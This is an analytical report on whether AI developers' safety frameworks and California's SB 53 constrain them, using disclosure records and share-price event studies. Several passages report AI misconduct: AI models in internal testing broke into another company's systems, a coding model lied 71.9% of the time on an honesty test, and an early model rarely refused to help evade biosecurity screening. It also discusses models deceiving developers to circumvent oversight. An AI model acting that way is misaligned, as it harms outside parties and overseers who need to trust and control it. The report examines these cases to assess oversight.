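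A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Whichever model produced it, a score more than twice as high looks like a material increase in performance. If Google did run further tests, it kept its promise to evaluate the model but left outsiders unable to check that it had.

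A numerical limit makes a breach easier to see, but doesn't necessarily prevent one. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. According to Gallagher, a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time. The limit may have led xAI to make that model more honest, or only honest enough to pass.

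California could narrow the gap between the two kinds of document by requiring more in the binding one. Ziosi and co-authors list how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices the state faces in implementing the law. More detail would help only if it included safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that even the best voluntary framework met only about a third of their standard, so a company can follow its own framework and still do little.

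### California's investigation

The state's first known formal inquiry began with the Hugging Face incident. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department says the investigation concerns incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. It describes monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law as a broader, continuing activity, so the investigation is not necessarily based on SB 53.

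A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence but does not accuse it of a violation. The Attorney General would have to sue and win before OpenAI paid a fine under SB 53. In February, his office had declined to confirm or deny that it was looking into GPT-5.3-Codex. Secrecy is normal at this stage, but it means an investigation adds little to the damage a breach does to a company's reputation unless the state announces the investigation.

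The incident itself fell outside the law's reporting rules, according to the state's view reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 requires developers to report certain "critical safety incidents". Most of the definition concerns death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model can break into another company's systems without meeting any of these conditions.

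The models were also still in internal testing, and most of the law's publication duties begin only when a developer releases a model. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident itself and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones within days. So the public learned of the most serious known incidents of the law's first year from the companies, and the law's reporting rule played no part. The companies may have expected the news to come out anyway, since at least one victim was another company. After OpenAI's disclosure, staying silent would also have been riskier for its rivals.

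Even though the incident wasn't reportable, OpenAI could still have violated SB 53 if it failed to carry out a risk assessment that its compliance framework required. The framework extends these assessments to internal use "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. The phrase "in some cases" would make a violation difficult to prove.

On August 21, OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the request directly to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behavior that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

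The request would commit OpenAI to more than its own policy does, because the company couldn't drop a statutory duty when it became inconvenient. But OpenAI had already decided to tighten its monitoring after the incident, so the new duty would require little extra work, and a law would place the same burden on its competitors. The proposed definition also covers little beyond the kind of incident that had just happened. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, wanted to go further and told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

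Before SB 53 took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, but its prediction has held up well. The public allegations against OpenAI came from a nonprofit that compared published documents, and the formal investigation followed an incident that OpenAI had made public.

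### Test results on the day of release

The promise to publish a safety report when a model is released is one of the few that outsiders can check by comparing dates. Developers did this voluntarily before 2026, and SB 53 now requires large developers to do so. OpenAI's record before and after the law took effect allows a rough comparison of voluntary and required reporting.

| Release | Date | System card |
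|---|---|---|
| Deep research | February 2, 2025 | 23 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT agent | July 17, 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | Same day |
| *SB 53 takes effect* | *January 1, 2026* | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | With the release |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17, 2026 | Same day |

OpenAI published on time for two of the four earlier releases and all three later ones. This is weak evidence that the law improved compliance, because even if it had made no difference, both lapses would have fallen among the four earlier releases 29% of the time. The table also covers only some of OpenAI's releases, and it includes the two lapses because they were well known. OpenAI said of the second lapse that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and SB 53 would still allow that argument for a model below its computing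 threshold.

The timing also makes it less likely that the law caused the improvement. OpenAI was already publishing on time in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records that the company treated the product as High in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, though no state law then required it to follow its framework. OpenAI followed the same practice in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, three weeks before the law took effect. The law may still make the practice harder to abandon, but that would become visible only when OpenAI had bad results and wanted to delay publishing them.

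Google's record is similar. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later. In February 2026, with the law in force, it released an updated Deep Think without a new safety report, then published a report on Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. If Gallagher is right that Deep Think and 3.1 Pro were the same model, Google was late both times, though the delay fell from about three weeks to one.

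A punctual report can still leave out important findings. The research group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, fifteen days after the launch, describes a test of whether an early version of the model would refuse to help people evade the screening of dangerous biological orders. SecureBio switched off the separate filters that screen users' requests, and the model itself rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI on October 30, and by November 6 it had a new version that refused every such request.

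OpenAI fixed the problem eleven days before release, after hearing from one outside tester and before the public knew about it. The fix probably required little of the company, and the versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so the episode does not show a commitment effect, which would require evidence of a sacrifice. It does show that developers can change a model quickly when information reaches them.

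OpenAI has both a binding and a voluntary framework, which also lets us compare the two kinds of promise within one company. It has published the voluntary High and Critical ratings for its major models, while the Midas Project found no tiers from the binding framework for any of the three releases it checked. If legal force made OpenAI more careful, we would expect the reverse. OpenAI's staff have worked with the voluntary levels since 2023, and the company may regard the binding framework's tiers as a translation for regulators. That would explain the difference, but it would also mean that the binding framework had not changed how OpenAI assessed its models.

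## What share prices show

A developer's share price reflects the expectations of investors, who lose money when they misjudge a company. If investors believe that a safety policy will delay a profitable model or attract customers, the price should move when the policy changes. Researchers measure such movements with event studies.

### How an event study works

On most days, part of a share's movement comes from the market as a whole. A researcher works out how the share usually moves with the market and subtracts that:

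AR = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on the day of the news, and M is the market's return. α is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and β (beta) is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. The abnormal return, AR, is what remains of R after subtracting α and β × M. If a share with a beta of 1.5 and an α of zero rises 4% while the market rises 2%, its abnormal return is 4% − (1.5 × 2%) = 1%.

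In *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997), A. Craig MacKinlay suggests estimating α and β from a period before the event, such as the previous 120 trading days. The same days show how large abnormal returns usually are. If their standard deviation is 2%, an abnormal return of 1% is not unusual, but one of 5% probably has a cause.

The researcher also has to know when investors learned the news and that nothing else affected the company at the time. News moves prices only to the extent that it surprises investors. If they already thought a governor was 80% likely to sign a bill, the signature will move prices by only a fifth of the law's full effect.

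### Tightening a policy, loosening it and making it binding

Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, is publicly traded, and its promise to use a filter tested by outsiders has a 20% chance of delaying its next model. A delay would cost $50 million. Investors who think Marlow would break the promise ignore it. Those who think Marlow is bound by it subtract the expected cost of $10 million from the company's value, then add whatever they expect it to earn from customers who trust the promise.

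If Marlow tightens the promise, a commitment effect would lower the firm's value by the cost of the extra delays and raise it by any gain in trust. But investors also learn from the announcement. They may conclude that Marlow has seen an alarming test result, which could lower the share price, or that its next model is much more capable than they had expected, which could raise it.

The share price is just as hard to interpret when Marlow loosens the promise. Marlow's value might rise by $10 million because it is free to release on time, or fall because investors infer that the filter doesn't work. A researcher who sees only the share price can't tell which mechanism moved it, whether it rises or falls.

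The cleanest test would come if a court ruled that Marlow's existing promise was legally enforceable. Everyone has already read the promise and its wording would stay the same, so the information effect would not move the share price. The commitment effect would, so a movement in either direction would be evidence of commitment. If being bound costs Marlow $10 million and the ruling makes customers trust it enough to bring in another $4 million, its value falls by $6 million. If they bring in $25 million, its value rises by $15 million.

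SB 53 did not provide this test, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares when Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and both companies wrote separate documents to comply with it. A ruling that a voluntary framework is enforceable would be a closer test. Investors would also learn from it how courts are likely to treat AI companies in general, so a researcher would want to check whether share prices rose or fell more for developers with demanding promises than for those with vague ones.

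### Forecasts and promises at central banks

Economists have a similar problem with central banks. When a bank announces that interest rates will probably stay low for two years, it may be forecasting a weak economy or promising to keep rates low even if the economy recovers. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012), Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans and colleagues called the forecast Delphic, after the Greek oracle, and the promise Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy also used the image of being tied to the mast to describe what readers thought the company had done.

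Both kinds of announcement lower the interest rates that investors expect, so rates alone can't distinguish them. In *Deconstructing Monetary Policy Surprises* (2020), Marek Jarociński and Peter Karadi compared movements in interest rates and share prices within half an hour of each announcement. If rates fall and shares rise, investors have mainly reacted to cheaper borrowing, which is good for companies. If both fall, investors have mainly concluded that the bank knows something bad about the economy.

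The closest equivalent to an interest rate for an AI developer is a price that tracks what the developer will do. A prediction market could offer a contract that pays $1 if Marlow releases its next model by June. If Marlow tightens its policy and the contract's price falls from 60 cents to 30, traders expect the model to be late. If Marlow's shares jump while the contract stays at 60 cents, investors are probably reacting to something other than an expected delay.

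Rivals' shares could serve as another second price.

| Developer's shares | Rivals' shares | What investors may expect |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Rise | A costly delay that sends customers to rivals |
| Rise | Fall | A more cautious developer that wins customers from rivals |
| Rise | Rise | Better prospects for AI generally, or less intense competition |
| Fall | Fall | Worse prospects for AI generally, or stricter laws for everyone |

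When the share prices move in opposite directions, the news probably concerns one developer and not the whole industry. That doesn't show whether the policy binds the developer or only informs outsiders, since a report that Marlow's filter is weak would also send customers to its rivals. The release contract would help distinguish the two, because a weak filter need not change the release date.

OpenAI is Anthropic's closest rival, so their share prices would make the best comparison, but OpenAI isn't listed. It has indicated that it may go public next year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, is listed, but it is a weaker comparison because it owns part of Anthropic and makes most of its money from advertising.

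### Anthropic's first two weeks on the market

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on November 19, 2026. This gave researchers a share price that depended almost entirely on how one AI developer performed.

| Date | Price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | $97.17 at the close | Opened at $111.50 |
| November 20 | $87.28 during trading | AI shares fell widely |
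| November 24 | $82.78 in early trading | First fall below the $83 offer price |
| November 25 | About $82.80 at the close | Start of the rebound |
| November 27 | $91.88 at the close | Nasdaq Composite index up 2.31% |
| November 30 | $106.45 at the close | Anthropic announced its delay |
| December 2 | $112.71 in the morning | Rebound continued |
| December 3 | $121.04 at the close | Sixth daily rise in a row |

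The early fall seems to have had little to do with safety. IANS's *Anthropic slides nearly 10 pc after blockbuster IPO debut* (2026) attributes the second-day drop to a wider sell-off in AI shares. Reuters adds that investors doubted whether spending on AI would pay off soon enough, and worried about obstacles to building data centres and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership. Morgan Stanley had also closed a position meant to support Anthropic's share price after the listing. One fund manager called the fall below $83 "the real price discovery", according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026).

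Anthropic is hard to value even without a dispute about safety. AAP's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026) points out that investors have only a short record of its growth and profits. The company is valued at about 40 times the past year's sales, so its value depends mostly on future revenue, and a small change in expectations can move the share price a lot.

### The jump on November 30

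On November 30, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. The shares closed up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq rose 1.45%, according to a Korean market report by 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. If α is zero, the abnormal return depends on beta as follows:

- With a beta of 1, it is 15.86 − 1.45 = 14.41%, or about $177 billion of Anthropic's market value.
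- With a beta of 2, it is 15.86 − 2 × 1.45 = 12.96%, or about $159 billion.

The choice of beta matters little. Beta would have to be about 11 for the market's rise to explain the whole jump.

A bigger problem is that nobody yet knew how far Anthropic's shares moved on an ordinary day. Investors had seen only five daily changes since the first close, compared with 120 in MacKinlay's example. Based on reported prices, these were roughly −10%, 0%, −7%, +2% and +11%, with a standard deviation of about 8%. The jump was about two standard deviations above the average, which would just about count as significant if the record were long.

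With only five observations, however, the standard deviation is very uncertain. Allowing for that uncertainty, a movement as unusual as the one on November 30 would happen by chance about one day in seven, and the shares would have had to rise by about 24% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This is rough because some closing prices are estimates and a new share may be most volatile in its first days. A researcher could instead use a beta and a standard deviation from other large new listings, such as SpaceX, though this assumes that Anthropic's shares behave like theirs.

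The shares were also rising before the essay. On November 27, the previous trading day, they gained 10.98%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). That is an abnormal return of 8.7% assuming a beta of 1, or 6.4% assuming a beta of 2.

The shares kept rising afterwards. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) describes another large gain on the morning of December 2. By the next day's close, the shares had gained 13.7% in three sessions, while the Nasdaq had gained 1.2%. Some of this could be a slow reaction to the essay, but if so, it is unclear when the reaction ended.

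A shorter window would exclude some of the other influences. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported at 8:53 a.m. New York time that the shares were up more than 3% in premarket trading. Axios published its story on the essay, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), at 9:07. The shares were up about 7% at the 9:30 opening, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

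About 4 percentage points of the rise came in the 37 minutes around the first reports of the essay. This period is the closest to Jarociński and Karadi's half-hour window, and it suggests a much smaller effect than the full day's return. The 4 points may understate the essay's effect, since investors need time to read a long essay and Amodei may have posted it before 8:53. They may also overstate it, because other news about Anthropic was circulating that morning.

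### Other reasons to buy that day

Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Rumours of a breakthrough had circulated over the weekend, though Nolan writes that Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown. Shares in the cybersecurity companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by 11.9% and 10.1%, and those in Zscaler and CrowdStrike by more than 8%. These rises are good evidence that the encryption news moved prices that day. The news may have raised Anthropic's price too, since a company whose models can find such weaknesses has something valuable to sell.

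Index funds were another source of demand. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to widely used share indexes at the close on November 30, so funds that track those indexes had to buy. Dina cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that such funds could eventually buy up to 30% of the shares on offer. Investors had known about the addition for at least six days and could have bought in advance, but heavy buying in one afternoon can still push a price up.

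If those orders had been the main cause, the price would probably have fallen back once the funds finished buying. It did slip by about 2% before trading opened on December 1, according to *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网, but it closed higher that day and on the next two. Index buying doesn't guarantee a rise either. SpaceX fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100, according to AAP.

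中财网 also credits bargain hunters and favourable ratings from brokers. Two of the three brokers it names had published their ratings by November 24, so at least those ratings were not new. Trading volume was 2.3 times that of the previous session, but that session was the day after Thanksgiving, when the American market closes early. The increase is therefore weak evidence of a strong reaction to the essay.

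The Korean and Chinese reports also give safety as a reason for the rise, on the view that the delay reassured investors. That is possible, but neither report describes evidence that would separate this effect from the other causes. Reporters often have to explain a price movement within hours, and a prominent announcement that morning is an easy explanation.

Rivals' share prices are slightly more informative. Alphabet rose 7.4%, far more than the market. It should have fallen if investors expected Anthropic's caution to win customers from Google, and Anthropic should have fallen if they expected it to lose customers because of the delay. Both rose, so investors may have seen the news as good for AI companies in general, or hoped that Anthropic's delay would lead its rivals to spend less on racing it.

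Alphabet's stake in Anthropic can't account for much of the rise in Alphabet's share price. Anthropic gained $190 billion in market value that day. If Alphabet owned a tenth of Anthropic, its stake would have gained $19 billion, or about half a percent of Alphabet's $4 trillion market value. But Alphabet may have had good news of its own.

Chipmakers' share prices don't suggest that investors expected a slower AI race. Fewer or later training runs should mean fewer chip orders, but Broadcom rose 3.8% and the memory maker Micron 6.7%. Nvidia rose 1.4%, about as much as the market.

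### What Anthropic delayed

News reports disagree about what Anthropic postponed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's public release. Nolan's headline also mentions a release, but her article says the company had pushed back training.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's essay. In it, he writes that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It may wait longer if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January.

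The confusion probably comes from two other delays in the same essay: Anthropic's pause on general releases until it had better misuse classifiers, and its limit on staff use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei did not link the six-week period to either.

Investors have reason to care whether a delay affects a model's release or the start of its training. A late release costs sales immediately, while a late start to training costs them months later, and the company may recover some of the time by shortening another stage. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so even losing six weeks' revenue would cost it about $7.8 billion, or 0.6% of what the company was worth before the essay. The abnormal return on November 30 was a gain more than twenty times as large.

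A delay could cost much more than that if Anthropic permanently lost its lead. It could also save the company from an expensive theft or accident. But an effect of 0.6% in either direction would be undetectable in a share price that was moving by about 8% a day.

Anthropic's published policy also doesn't seem to have required the delay. Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy lists two conditions for a delay, a clear lead or careful competitors, and Amodei cites neither. He describes American frontier developers as rarely more than a few months apart, which hardly suggests a clear lead. He also writes that the company had recently decided to require a higher standard than it then met, and he calls the actions in the essay "voluntary and unilateral".

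The share price is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's policy binds the company, even if the delay caused the whole rise. At most, the rise could show that investors welcomed a delay the company had chosen. In that case, the delay served shareholders' interests, and Anthropic had a financial reason to delay even without a policy.

The essay covered more than the delay. Besides moving staff to safety work, Anthropic planned to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei also proposed a law that would impose a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on the whole industry. An investor might have disliked the delay but bought the shares anyway, because a law that slowed every developer could protect Anthropic's position. An event study measures only the combined reaction to all of these announcements.

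Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time, which may allow a better test. If Anthropic writes the 14-day wait into its policy, or a legislature makes it compulsory, investors will already know what the wait involves. A share price movement would then be better evidence of a commitment effect, especially if investors hadn't expected the new rule.

The effect of a safety policy change on Anthropic's share price would be hard to isolate in December, when other events could also move the price. Up to 303 million restricted shares may become available for sale on December 15, and Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). News about a rival can also move the whole sector. On December 4, the Nasdaq fell 2.37% after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year and that Nvidia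 would miss a filing deadline, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

### Larger companies and existing studies

Older listed developers have the long price records that Anthropic lacks, but they are so large that a safety policy barely affects their value. If a policy costs a $4 trillion company $1 billion, its shares should fall by 0.025%. If the company's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, a typical daily movement is 60 times as large as the policy's effect.

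A single announcement would stand out only if it changed such a company's value by about $120 billion, or two standard deviations. To detect the $1 billion effect, a researcher would have to average more than 14,000 similar announcements. So if a large developer's share price stays flat after it changes its framework, that is almost no evidence that investors ignored the change.

Anthropic is smaller, but for now its shares are an even weaker test. A $1 billion effect is 0.07% of its value on November 30, and its shares' typical daily movement has been more than 100 times as large. If the daily standard deviation eventually settles at 2%, it will be about 28 times the effect, which would make Anthropic's shares roughly twice as informative as those of the $4 trillion company.

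To study a commitment to disclose, researchers could instead measure the bid-ask spread, as the German accounting study did. The spread is a cost of trading a share and tends to be steadier than the share's price, so a modest change may be easier to see.

There appear to be no published event studies of a developer's safety policy. Existing studies of AI news are about the technology's progress. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) found that after the release of ChatGPT, shares in companies whose workers' tasks were more exposed to generative AI earned about 0.4 percentage points more per day than shares in less exposed companies. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term bond yields fell around the releases of major models in 2023 and 2024. Both studies used prices across a whole market, which averages out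 much of the noise in a single company's shares.

Mine owners lost an average of 0.39% of their value after disclosing an imminent-danger order, which is a better guide to the size of effect to expect from safety news. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a researcher needs roughly 100 announcements to detect a 0.39% effect. Mine inspectors issue orders often enough for such a study, but Anthropic has revised its main safety policy only eight times in three years, all before its shares were listed.
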